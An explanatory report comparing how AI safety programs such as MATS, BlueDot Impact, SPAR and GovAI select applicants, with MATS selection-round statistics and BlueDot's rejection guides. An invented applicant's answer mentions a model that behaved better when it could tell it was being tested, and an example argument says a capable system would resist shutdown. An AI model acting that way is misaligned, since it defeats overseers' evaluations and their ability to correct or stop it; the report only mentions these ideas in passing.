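# What AI safety fellowships and courses reward in their applicants: aptitude, argument or stated concern

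## The programs and the path of an application

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, at worst on the scale of human extinction. Few universities teach it as a separate subject. People mostly enter it through short programs that nonprofits and student groups run, and some of these programs now receive many times more applications than they have places. How the organizers choose applicants shapes the field, since many of those who get in stay. MATS, a research fellowship in AI alignment, transparency and security, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in those areas.

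### What the programs offer

Open introductory courses require the least of newcomers. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs the best-known ones, in which participants read a set curriculum and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. On its advice page *Getting into the MATS Program*, MATS recommends BlueDot's material to beginners and to professionals from other fields who want a high-level familiarity with AI safety. Anyone can study the readings alone, but BlueDot has to limit places in the discussion groups because each group needs a facilitator.

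University student groups run something similar, which they call a "fellowship". It is usually a weekly reading group that lasts a term, led by an older student, with no stipend. A group with four facilitators and six places per facilitator can take twenty-four people, however many sign up.

In mentored research fellowships, fellows do research under an established researcher, and some programs pay them for it. MATS advertised its summer 2026 round as twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or remote, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. For the 120 fellows MATS planned to host, the stipends and computing alone total more than $3.2 million. Mentors' time is also scarce. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and the mentors have their own research to do at places like Anthropic, Google DeepMind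 and Redwood Research. MATS also selects among mentors, and the share it accepted fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. SPAR, a mentored program that is remote and part-time and pays no stipend, can admit more people. In 2025 it took about 300 in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

### Three things an applicant might be good at

An organizer with too few places could be looking for any of several qualities, and it helps to pull them apart with invented people.

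Petra has *technical aptitude*, meaning skill at research, programming, machine learning or mathematics that she can show through a record or a test. She has published two machine-learning papers and finishes coding tests early. She has never thought much about whether AI could be dangerous, and she wants a fellowship because the problems look hard.

Hugh teaches philosophy and can't program. His strength is *engagement with arguments*, the ability to understand, criticize and extend the reasoning about AI risk. When given the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off, he will find the premise it most depends on and describe a case where that premise fails. He thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but this quality doesn't depend on which conclusion he reaches.

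Lucia shows *stated concern*, meaning what an applicant says about how much catastrophic AI worries or motivates her. She left a marketing job because of this worry, but she has no research record, and when someone asks how the catastrophe would happen, she repeats what she heard on a podcast.

Real applicants rarely fit neatly into one of these categories, and their individual answers are even harder to sort. Suppose an applicant answers the question "Why do you want to work on AI safety?" by saying that she spent the spring trying to reproduce an experiment in which a model behaved better whenever it could tell it was being tested. The effect vanished in a smaller model, so she thinks the published explanation must be incomplete, and she gives a reason. She has turned down a job to continue the work because, if models can behave well only during tests, nobody will know which ones are dangerous.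 A grader who gives this answer full marks may have been responding to the experiment, the objection to the published explanation or the sacrifice, and the mark doesn't show which.

Many programs use the term *mission alignment* for an applicant's commitment to the program's purpose, but the term can mix belief, motive and career plan. The qualities that programs look for also tend to strengthen each other. Somebody who is frightened of AI will probably read more about it, and somebody who reads more may start building things. So a program could reward concern without meaning to, or reward skill while believing that it rewards concern. Finding out which requires looking at each question or test separately and, where the data exist, at which applicants passed.

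### A record of one selection round

The fullest data come from *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a set of 31 analyses covering five rounds of applications up to summer 2026. It is unsigned, dated 10 May 2026, and hosted on its own site rather than the MATS website. It draws on individual applications and mentors' evaluations of their fellows, which presumably only MATS holds, so it appears to be internal work done to help redesign the autumn 2026 round. The method notes in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cite a file named CLAUDE.md, where users of Anthropic's coding assistant keep their instructions, so a language model probably did a fair share of the analysis.

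MATS itself lists some weaknesses in the analysis. A fault in the summer 2026 form swapped two panels of follow-up questions about applicants' earlier AI safety programs and courses. The analysts tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so a few will look real by chance. The summer 2026 program had only just started in May, so for that round there was evidence about whom the mentors wanted, but none about how well anyone did afterwards.

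The pages also give inconsistent numbers for how many people reached the last stage. The general description gives "about 600", the main count gives 804 and a later part gives 1,064. The commentary sometimes contradicts the figures beside it, and in those cases the figures are more reliable.

### From the form to the offer

Suppose Petra applied to MATS for summer 2026. The form opened on 16 December and closed on 18 January. MATS (2026) estimated in a post for prospective applicants that most people would finish it in one to two hours. She described her background, experience and motivation, ranked a list of AI risks, and chose the research tracks that interested her. A track is a broad area such as Empirical (experiments on AI systems) or Theory.

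A language model then screened the forms. It removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested which *streams* might suit the rest. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors that ranks its own applicants. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the screen.

Next, a language model graded the applicants' materials against written rubrics. On the Empirical track, those grades went into a *composite score*, a weighted sum of skill ratings that largely decided who advanced. This stage cut 1,187 people, about 60% of those still in the running. Together with the first screen, it removed 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants, nearly two thirds, mostly based on a language model's grading and before the streams had begun their own review.

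Some applicants advanced by special routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports 14 who advanced because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and another 133 whom MATS added because the language model had recommended them to particular streams.

If Petra was among the 804 remaining applicants, she then chose her streams. Mentors read the applications, and many set a *work test* (a graded sample of the actual work) or held interviews. In all, 519 people got at least this far with a stream. Only 189 made any stream's ranked list. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list, with decisions due between mid-March and early April.

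The odds differed by track. The figures below are MATS's counts, except the last column, which is calculated from them. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person may be counted in more than one row.

| Track | Applied | Reached the streams | Ranked | Offered | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
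| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |

By MATS's own counts, Compute Infrastructure applicants passed at lower rates than Empirical applicants at every stage, and Theory applicants passed at a higher rate at only one, when streams drew up their lists. This contradicts MATS's commentary, which says that both groups passed at higher rates than Empirical applicants at most stages. Empirical applicants had the best chance of an offer and were by far the largest group, so conclusions about "MATS applicants" largely describe people who want to run experiments.

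MATS has already changed its selection procedure, so descriptions of it need a date. The winter 2027 round, whose applications closed on 6 September 2026, had seven tracks, a short reasoning test in the first form, and a matching process that uses both applicants' rankings of streams and streams' rankings of applicants.

### How scarce the places have become

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7% of applicants.

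That last figure isn't good evidence that selection became less strict, because an offer isn't quite an acceptance, and MATS had shortened the form for 2026, so the applicant pools may differ between the two years. The safer reading is that the rate fell steeply between 2022 and 2025 and has been in the mid-single digits since then.

The number of applicants has grown, though not in every round. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for five successive rounds. (The last figure is seven higher than the 2,203 above because it includes duplicates.) Some of the final increase may be due to the shorter form. The number of places has grown too. In a fundraising appeal, Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, described a program of 100 fellows twice a year, with plans to expand the summer and winter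 rounds to 120 each and add a fall round. MATS has since opened the fall round and moved to three fellowships a year. The series can't yet include winter 2027 because offers for that round go out in November.

An average rate also hides large differences between applicants. In MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to an earlier round and 6.2% of first-timers. Returners may have improved by persisting, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied; MATS can't separate the two effects. The gap narrows considerably among people who reached the streams, so most of the returners' advantage came from passing the earlier stages more often.

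### Correlation and AUC

Whether a question or test "works" as a screen usually comes down to one of two numbers.

Among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, MATS found a correlation of 0.25 between the composite score and the number of streams that ranked a person. Higher scorers tended to be ranked by more streams, with a great many exceptions. A *correlation* measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no consistent trend) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Suppose four applicants are ordered by test score, then again by how many streams ranked them. If the two orders agree, the correlation between them is 1. If the lowest and third-lowest scorers trade places in the second order, it drops to 0.2, which is close to the MATS figure.

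The *AUC* ("area under the curve") suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one, so a coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1. If the selected applicants scored 80 and 60, and the unselected ones scored 70, 50 and 40, there are six possible pairs. The selected applicant scored higher in all but one of them (60 against 70), so the AUC is five sixths, or 0.83.

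If the program had thrown out everyone below 55 before the final choice, only 80, 60 and 70 would be left. That leaves two pairs, the selected person scores higher in one of them, and the AUC is 0.5. The test hasn't changed, but it looks useless because the people it was good at telling apart have already gone. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A correlation weakens when one observes only people who already scored high, and this affects nearly every number from the late stages of a selective program.

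Across all 1,683 Empirical applicants, MATS reports that the composite score predicted whom the streams would rank with an AUC of 0.82. Much of that result is circular, because a low composite kept most people from reaching a stream. Among the 791 who applied to streams, the AUC was 0.68, which is a fairer, if perhaps slightly harsh, test of whether mentors agreed with the score. If we picked one ranked and one unranked person from that group at random, the unranked person would have the higher score about one time in three.

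## What programs tell applicants they are looking for

Applicants usually read a program's criteria before they see its application form. The current advice page from MATS says that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", a track record of research or other relevant competency, and credible references. Petra, the machine-learning researcher who has never thought much about AI risk, has the track record and can find the references, but the mention of mission alignment may make her close the page.

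A published criterion can change who applies, and it probably changes what people write about themselves, but it is much weaker evidence of how reviewers decide. In November 2025, a month before applications opened for summer 2026, MATS put mission alignment at the top of its list of key qualities. Yet the composite score that largely decided who advanced on the Empirical track combined research skills, technical execution and soft skills, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one of the MATS analyses. None of these categories is about motive. MATS did ask about motivation on the first form, and streams could weigh it later, so it may have counted at some stage, but applicants couldn't tell from the page when or how much it counted.

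SPAR's *Advice for applying*, from the spring 2026 round, explains that mentors, rather than the organizers who wrote it, decide whom to shortlist, and that each mentor uses their own criteria.

### Eight programs side by side

Besides MATS, BlueDot and SPAR, five other programs publish criteria detailed enough to compare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, funds fellows to do four months of experimental safety research mentored by its staff. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra and lists its criteria in *Astra Fellowship*. ARENA is a four- to five-week machine-learning boot camp in London for about 30 people. LASR Labs, also in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes a research paper in 13 weeks. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers three-month fellowships in policy research and gives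 its fullest list of criteria in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

Besides aptitude, engagement and concern, some criteria are about *career intention*, meaning the work an applicant plans to do after the program. This can differ from concern, since an applicant might want a job on a safety team because the research is interesting, while someone very worried about AI might plan to keep working as a dentist.

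The table also shows how firmly a program asks for something. "Required" covers wording such as "must", "should" or "requirement". MATS's *Policy and Governance* page from the autumn 2026 round, for example, gives strong motivation and evidence of ability as the "primary requirements". "Preferred" covers softer phrases like "you may be a good fit if" and "we like to see". "Described" means that the program says what it does or whom it has in mind, without asking for anything. LASR Labs, for instance, describes itself as working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), but every item on its list of what it looks for is a skill. ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, similarly mentions catastrophic risks when it describes the work its winter 2027 fellows will do. A reader could easily mistake either description for an entry condition.

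BlueDot's row is based on the pages for two current courses, *Technical AI Safety* and *Frontier AI Governance*. SPAR's row is also based on the eligibility notes in its *Research program for AI risks*. Policy expertise and writing count as skills.

| Program and round | Skill or expertise | Engagement with arguments | Stated concern | Career intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | Required: technical aptitude, research potential or operational experience | Required: familiarity with AI risk models | Required: "strong motivation to contribute to AI safety" | Preferred: a career in AI safety research |
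| BlueDot Impact, current courses | Required for the technical course: the basics of how language models learn | Preferred for the governance course: readiness to "defend and revise your views" | Described: people who know that "AI safety matters" | Described: people weighing a move into the field |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Preferred: a technical or policy background that fits the project | Preferred: reasons why a proposed solution would work | None listed | None listed |
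| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Required: fluent Python. Preferred: a strong technical background | None listed | Preferred: "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" | Preferred: full-time safety research and interest in a job at Anthropic |
| Constellation (Astra), January 2026 | Preferred: technical or other relevant experience | Preferred for the strategy stream: "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks" | Preferred: "motivated to reduce catastrophic risks" | Preferred: a full-time safety role or founding an organization |
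| ARENA, October 2026 | Required: some mathematics and coding | Preferred: a solid idea of how one could best contribute | Preferred: people who "genuinely care about AI safety" | Preferred: goals that the boot camp would serve |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | Preferred: machine-learning engineering, quantitative and research skills | Preferred: ability to explain how a project would have an impact | None listed | Described: people who want to join a technical safety team within a year |
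| GovAI, summer 2026 | Preferred: relevant expertise and clear writing | Preferred: even-handed research and good judgement about research directions | None listed | Preferred: "serious interest" in an AI governance career |

All eight programs ask for some skill or knowledge, though BlueDot's governance course asks for very little. Four list concern or motivation as a criterion, and five list a career intention. Outside MATS, every requirement in the table is about skill. MATS requires motivation, but in its announcement for winter 2027 it described the people it was looking for by their reasoning, research potential, writing and policy experience, without mentioning motive.

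All eight programs also encourage people who don't meet every criterion to apply. BlueDot tells them to "Apply anyway", and LASR Labs and Anthropic add that people from underrepresented groups tend to doubt themselves more. This encouragement probably brings in good people who would otherwise have stayed away, but it also makes the lists of criteria harder to use, because a reader can't tell which unmet criteria would lead to rejection.

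### How much skill the programs ask for

Programs mean very different levels of skill by "technical". BlueDot expects applicants to its technical course to know roughly how language model training works, and it offers a two-hour online course that teaches enough. ARENA wants people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. LASR Labs wants machine-learning engineering experience and, though it sets no fixed requirement, expects successful applicants to have done some relevant research, industry work or doctoral study. In January 2026, MATS described its ideal applicant as having research experience in a technical field, generally at postgraduate level, or a background suited to policy work.

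SPAR doesn't require research experience, and most of its organizers' advice is about matching skills to projects. An excellent applicant may be rejected because the mentor needed an economist or someone who had used a particular programming tool. Competition also varies by project. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for those who applied to six to ten.

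SPAR sensibly uses those figures to encourage people to apply widely, but part of the difference may lie in the applicants. Somebody who writes eight careful applications is probably keener, and may be better prepared, than somebody who writes one. The increase is also smaller than it would be if each application had the same, independent chance of success. People who submit one or two applications succeed 13% of the time, which implies about a 9% chance per application. At that rate, someone who submits eight would have about a 50% chance of at least one acceptance, but the actual figure was a third. Mentors may therefore differ less in their tastes than SPAR's advice implies, or people may apply first to the projects that suit them best.

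### Knowing the arguments or criticizing them

Programs that ask for engagement with arguments often ask only for familiarity with them. MATS tells applicants that they should already know AI risk models, which explain how AI could cause serious harm. In January 2026 it set the expected level at what someone would learn from a BlueDot course. The strategy stream at Astra asks for "strong familiarity" with catastrophic risks. Lucia, who can repeat what she heard on a podcast, already partly meets these criteria. They don't measure Hugh's talent for finding the faulty premise in an argument.

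Some programs come closer to asking for argument. BlueDot's governance course asks people to arrive ready to read critically and to change their views. GovAI applicants need to produce even-handed research and be comfortable expressing uncertainty. If people propose an experiment, SPAR advises them to explain the rationale, the data they expect and how the result would advance AI safety. LASR Labs looks for the ability to develop a "theory of change", an explanation of how a project would lead to its intended effect. This overlaps with what other programs call a path to impact, and an applicant can do it well while thinking that the danger is small.

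These programs don't quite invite skeptics to apply. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* promises "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship", but this seems to refer mainly to political differences, as one would expect of a program in Washington. MATS runs a residency for people who want to found organizations, and its *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* asks for "mission-aligned people" with an original perspective on how to reduce important risks.

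Individual mentors can be more adventurous about whom they look for. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes one stream's ideal candidate as someone equally at home with economic theory and human history, and gives the economists Robin Hanson and David Friedman as examples. Hanson is a longtime critic of the more alarming predictions about AI. The description doesn't mention his views on AI, so this is weak evidence that skeptics are welcome, but he would be an odd example to choose if applicants had to agree about the danger.

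### Interest, commitment and agreement

Programs differ in the motivation they ask for. GovAI asks for a "serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". Its call for fellows starting in early 2027, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, again invites people who want to help decision-makers through the arrival of advanced AI, a goal that someone could share without expecting a disaster. MATS wants applicants who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance". Anthropic and Constellation ask for a specific motive, which is to reduce catastrophic risks.

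None of the eight programs requires applicants, in its published criteria, to agree that the risk is *high*. The closest is an older BlueDot Impact page, probably from before its current courses, that helps readers decide whether they are the right fit. BlueDot describes its courses there as meant for people who "recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies" and are motivated to act. That requires only a very modest belief, and not one specifically about AI, since the page also covers BlueDot's courses on pandemics. The other criteria on the page concern character and plans: caring deeply about the future of humanity, and being willing to change careers or start an organization. The only people BlueDot actively discourages from applying are those who can't spare five hours a week.

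Applicants' commitment to reducing AI risk doesn't have to match how likely they think catastrophe is. Suppose Hugh puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 2%. With about eight billion people alive, that is 160 million deaths on average, and he might reasonably devote his career to reducing that risk. He would meet Constellation's criterion, but someone who put the chance at 60%, decided that nobody could do anything about it and chose unrelated work would not.

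The wording still excludes some people, or at least makes it awkward for them to apply honestly. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is practically zero would struggle to say they want to reduce it. So would a researcher whose worry about AI is that it will discriminate against job applicants, however serious and well informed that worry is. ARENA's phrase about making AI development "go well" and GovAI's phrase leave more room for her. Petra doesn't object to the goal, but she hasn't thought about it, so she would have to develop a motive before she could truthfully state one.

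Single words are weak evidence of what a program wants, though. When it launched its fellowship, Anthropic welcomed newcomers who had exceptional technical ability and "a genuine commitment to / interest in" developing safe AI, as if the two were interchangeable. On its current program page, Anthropic tells applicants that it cares much more about research ability than credentials. An undated repost of that page, Gravityer's *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, includes a heading for motivation, under which applicants should be "excited about reducing catastrophic risks". It is hard to believe that Anthropic chose the word "excited" to change who gets in, even though excitement and commitment are different.

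Constellation, which runs Astra, also manages the applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship, which may explain why the two programs use similar wording. The four programs that list concern are therefore slightly weaker evidence of four separate judgements about what the field needs.

### The reasons organizers give

MATS gives the most explicit reason for wanting commitment. It tells applicants that it is a nonprofit funded by donations, has no financial stake in the AI industry, and aims only to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it wants people who are committed to that work and "not just a general career in AI". This is meant to discourage careerists, not someone like Hugh, who has doubts about the likelihood of catastrophe.

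MATS's goal is a reason to want fellows whose later work reduces risk, but it isn't evidence that commitment produces such work. Commitment might predict who stays in safety work, since a fellow who learns to run experiments on language models can sell that skill to companies with no interest in safety, often for more money. That is plausible, but MATS offers no evidence for it on the page, and a career plan or a record of turning down other work might predict staying just as well.

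Other organizers talk more directly about where people end up, and for them a participant who learns a lot and then leaves the field is a partial loss. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and it wants to place even more people in the most influential jobs. For its strategy stream, Constellation argues that the field lacks people who understand its gaps well enough to found projects and take charge of whole problems, so it asks for strategic taste and initiative as well as knowledge. BlueDot calls itself a "talent pipeline" and looks for promising participants during its courses to introduce to employers. Anthropic is itself an employer, and more than 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time.

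Programs that emphasize skill have more immediate needs. SPAR's mentors get help with their projects, so they look for people who can do the tasks. LASR Labs has 13 weeks to get each team from a question to a submitted paper. It treats judging which research matters as something participants can learn, and spends the first week having them criticize possible projects before they choose one.

LASR Labs does not list motive among its criteria, yet it reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS reports 75% for its pre-2026 alumni. The two organizations may count differently, and LASR Labs says it suits people who want to join a safety team within a year, so many applicants with other plans have probably ruled themselves out. Still, the LASR Labs figure is some evidence that a program that doesn't ask for commitment can get people who stay in the field.

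## Career-plan questions on introductory course forms

Introductory courses can't ask for much of a research record, since most of their applicants don't have one yet. BlueDot instead asks applicants what they would do after the course. It looks for a *path to impact*, an account of how the course would lead to work that reduces AI risk.

In 2024 BlueDot Impact ran a twelve-week online course on AI governance, the policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. After the April round, it published a guide for the next applicants that sorted the rejected applications by fault and illustrated the faults with invented answers (BlueDot Impact, 2024). Four faults accounted for 92% of the rejections. A few months later, BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) did the same for its course on alignment, the technical research on making AI systems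 do what people intend.

| Fault | Governance course, April 2024 | Alignment course, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to impact too vague | 37% | 54% |
| Misunderstood the course's focus | 32% | 35% |
| Path to impact too complex | 17% | under 1% |
| Contradictory goals | 6% | under 1% |
| Achievements unclear or missing | not listed | 5% |
| Anything else | 8% | 5% |

### From an answer to a decision

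In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) of BlueDot describes how it made decisions in an alignment round shortly before these two. Reviewers relied mostly on three open questions, leaning slightly toward professionals and away from high-school students. They scored each application on several measures, then combined the scores with some subjective judgement into one of five ratings, from "strong no" to "strong yes". After a second pass, they usually accepted everyone rated "weak yes" or "strong yes" and some of those rated "neutral".

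The faults in the table were identified separately from this process. For the alignment course, BlueDot Impact had a language model sort the rejected applications into seven categories after reviewers had made all their decisions, and staff then checked random samples. BlueDot describes the governance analysis as similar, so those percentages probably came from the same method. The categories record what the model, or whoever did the sorting, found wrong with each application, which may not be why a reviewer rejected it.

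There are also no matching figures for accepted applicants. If a third of them were just as vague, vagueness would explain very little. Some evidently were vague. Jones reviewed participants who had turned out well despite a "neutral" rating and thought the main problem with their applications had been a vague path to impact. He also thought BlueDot had probably rejected some good people.

Sorting each application into one category can hide other weaknesses too. The alignment course was technical, yet a lack of relevant skills appears only as part of the 5% under "anything else". An applicant who had no plan and couldn't program may have been counted only as vague. The large difference between the courses in overly complex paths is also hard to interpret, because the courses drew different people and BlueDot had been changing its form that spring.

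### Why wanting safe AI wasn't enough

The vague applicant in BlueDot Impact's governance guide predicts that AI will radically transform society within five years. The applicant wants to influence how people use AI safely, make better decisions and become a leader in their field. A reviewer would find nothing to dispute or check in this answer, which doesn't name the field, a job or a decision that the course would help with. BlueDot used almost the same answer in its alignment guide, with "alignment" in place of "governance".

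The strong applicants describe their next steps, explain how the course would help, and usually say how the work could make AI safer. One works on AI policy at a think tank and wants to write better-informed papers. Another, an insurance actuary, wants to move into governance research. The actuary has talked to friends in the field, spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate how much AI will add to cybersecurity risk, and seen interesting jobs at GovAI and Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

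A third strong applicant is finishing a master's degree in international relations and hasn't decided between AI policy and climate advocacy. They would use the course to help them choose and, if they chose AI, would apply to two named fellowships, to think tanks or for a job in Congress. A reviewer can see what this student would use the course for, even though the vague applicant sounds surer of the cause.

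None of the strong governance applicants mentions extinction or catastrophe. The international relations student is "quite concerned" that AI tools will accelerate conflict between countries, and a computer science student is "passionate about AI safety" and helps run a local group. One strong applicant in the alignment guide is choosing between tackling global poverty and preventing an AI catastrophe, but doesn't say how likely the catastrophe is. BlueDot made these applicants up, so they show what it wanted people to write but not whether real reviewers favored those who sounded frightened.

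A plan can also be specific and still fail. One invented applicant will finish a computer science degree, study environmental policy, work in investment banking, found a company that makes tools for programmers and, if that goes well, start an organization that audits advanced AI models. BlueDot says that it accepts unusual routes when they offer "a small chance of wild success, or a high chance of moderate success". This roughly means judging plans by expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the good it would do. Very few startups have a 70% chance of working out, but even if each of the five steps did, the whole plan would have a 17% chance. Reviewers have to guess both the chance and the benefit from a few paragraphs, so the rule may favor people who are comfortable promising a lot.

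The applicant with contradictory goals is about to start work on AI policy at the European Commission, but also plans to found a digital forensics company immediately after finishing the same degree. The applicant presents both plans as settled. Presenting them as two possible careers would have been fine, as it was for the student considering climate work.

### The two lawyers

BlueDot used two hypothetical lawyers to explain what its governance course was for. The one it calls "not a good fit" handles regulatory compliance at a bank, will soon be responsible for the bank's AI governance, and wants to set up sound procedures under the EU's AI Act. The one it calls a good fit works for Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and will soon be responsible for the commission's AI policy.

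Stated concern can't explain the difference, because neither lawyer expresses any. The bank's lawyer says more about safety, explaining that the course would improve it by helping the bank treat customers fairly. The regulator's lawyer wants to learn how other countries regulate AI but never says how this would make anyone safer. This answer is incomplete by BlueDot's standard, but a reader who knows what the commission does can infer the missing explanation.

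An applicant's job matters, but mainly the one they plan to move into. The actuary works for an insurance company and passes because they want to leave it for governance research. If the bank's lawyer had written about applying to the Data Protection Commission, that answer would probably have passed too. Adding a paragraph about human extinction to the original plan probably wouldn't have helped, since the course would still have taught little about running a bank's compliance department. BlueDot warned on the course's page, *AI Governance Course* (AI Safety Fundamentals), that the course wasn't for people who wanted to learn how to deploy AI safely in their business.

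It's harder to tell whether BlueDot's view of which risks matter also played a part, because the bank's lawyer has both the wrong job for the course and a different worry, fairness to customers. An example in the BlueDot Impact alignment guide separates the applicant's work from their concern more clearly. A data scientist wants to develop new methods for removing racial and gender bias from credit models. The course was meant to prepare people for technical research like this, but BlueDot calls the applicant only a "moderate fit". It would probably accept them if they had strong technical skills, but people working on catastrophic risks would get places first. At least on the alignment course, then, an applicant's choice of risk could decide between two otherwise suitable people.

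BlueDot wasn't looking for alarmed applicants, though. It thought most catastrophic risks were unlikely to materialize, and prioritized them because their impact could be huge and very few people were working on them. Hugh, the philosopher who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, could agree with that. The data scientist might be far more worried about AI than Hugh and still rank below him.

### What a path to impact measures

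A good answer shows some ability to plan, which is useful in a field with few standard careers. But the question puts people at a disadvantage if they want to take the course to find out what the careers are. BlueDot Impact did tell applicants that they could be uncertain, as long as they named the options they were considering and explained why. It has since created a separate exercise, *Personal Theory of Impact*, for people who have finished its introductory course and still don't know where they would be useful. The exercise takes at least 20 hours, and participants write a page or two on what they would spend six months doing. The 2024 form didn't require that much, but if a plan takes so much work after a course, many promising people won't have much of one beforehand.

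Jones reports that BlueDot also gave weight to writing skill when choosing governance participants, on the advice of experts in the field. This makes sense for people who may go on to draft policy papers, but it is hard on applicants who write in a second language or whose achievements need explaining. BlueDot warns in its guides that reviewers often can't interpret foreign grades, module codes or the names of obscure journals, and encourages applicants to use plain English. Language models have probably made it easier for applicants to write clearly, but applicants can also get a plausible career plan from a language model or a guide full of model answers.

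Applicants also need to know who employs people in the field. The actuary has friends in governance research, and the undecided student can name two fellowships that place people in the US government. Lucia, who left her marketing job because AI worried her, may be just as willing to do the work but may not know that any of these employers exist. Someone in a country with no AI policy institutes would have even less information to draw on.

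In the March 2024 alignment round, BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard about the course through LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and 58% of those who came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, but only 14% of the few who came from LinkedIn advertisements. Reviewers didn't consider the source unless applicants mentioned it in their main answers. Jones suggests that people from the two sites were more likely to share BlueDot's "framing of working on AI safety" and to have thought about their path to impact. Both explanations are plausible, and the acceptance rates don't show how much each one mattered. 80,000 Hours teaches people to plan careers around doing good, and BlueDot's own guides recommend its career guide, so its readers had in effect practiced for the career-plan question.

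Acceptance of BlueDot's aims seems to be a minimum requirement rather than something that earns extra credit. The data scientist working on credit models loses out. Among applicants who meet the requirement, those closest to doing relevant work probably have the advantage. Answers to the question reveal little about how applicants engage with arguments. The actuary's spreadsheet comes closest to showing this, but none of the strong governance applicants questions a claim about AI risk or explains how a disaster would happen, so Hugh could answer the question well without showing what he is best at.

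### What BlueDot has changed since 2024

By early 2025 BlueDot was also running a five-day governance course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*. BlueDot promised a "holistic approach" to applications and expected applicants to have basic knowledge of policy. Applications closed on a Thursday and BlueDot made its decisions by Friday, so it had little time to review the last ones.

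An undated guide to BlueDot's technical course, written after a review of about 1,000 applications, adds requirements that the 2024 guides had mostly given little emphasis. BlueDot Impact found that most rejected applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked technical readiness or shown too little commitment. Applicants can show readiness by building a small neural network or explaining a technical idea in writing, and commitment by organizing a reading group or setting aside time and money for a career change. Lucia could point to the job she gave up, but the podcast wouldn't help her much, since BlueDot wants evidence that people can work with the ideas as well as consume them.

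In the same guide, BlueDot praises applicants who name "specific risks they're concerned about". This is the closest it comes to rewarding stated concern, but it contrasts these applicants with people who speak broadly of making AI safer, so it seems to be rewarding precision. An applicant who is mildly worried about engineered pandemics would do better than one who is terrified of AI in general.

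Two undated guides, apparently from 2026, are stricter about timing. BlueDot Impact rejects about 75% of applicants to its Frontier AI Governance course and thinks most of those it rejects applied to the wrong course. It wants people who have already started engaging with the governance of the most advanced AI systems, can name a gap in their knowledge that the course would fill, and will act on what they learn within six months. Their plan has to be more specific than "apply for fellowships", a phrase BlueDot sees in dozens of applications every round. The undecided student from the 2024 guide would probably be rejected now. The student names the fellowships, which might be specific enough, but doesn't describe having done anything in AI governance yet.

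BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants even for AGI Strategy, its introductory course, and looks for people who are "already taking action". It advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but if it picks people who were about to move into such roles anyway, some would have found them without the course.

Both guides are also clearer about which concerns fall outside the courses. They direct people interested in corporate compliance to professional certificates and those interested in bias in hiring tools to other courses. In 2024, the data scientist working on credit models was still considered a moderate fit for the alignment course.

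BlueDot's current course pages are more welcoming. On the *AGI Strategy* page, BlueDot tells people who don't know which direction to take that the course is for finding one. It also says it doesn't care about their CV, whereas its guide to the same course says only that the CV isn't all that counts. The governance guide treats AGI Strategy as a prerequisite, but the current governance page doesn't require any earlier course. BlueDot may have relaxed its rules after writing the guides, or it may not have updated them. It also asks a demanding version of the plan question on the form for its *Career Transition Grants*, which takes about 45 minutes and requests a theory of change and milestones.

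None of these guides and pages explains how BlueDot now scores or weights answers, so Jones's 2024 account is still the most detailed. The two later guides add that BlueDot uses the application to infer how someone would behave in a small discussion group. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and it values "effort, agency and clarity".

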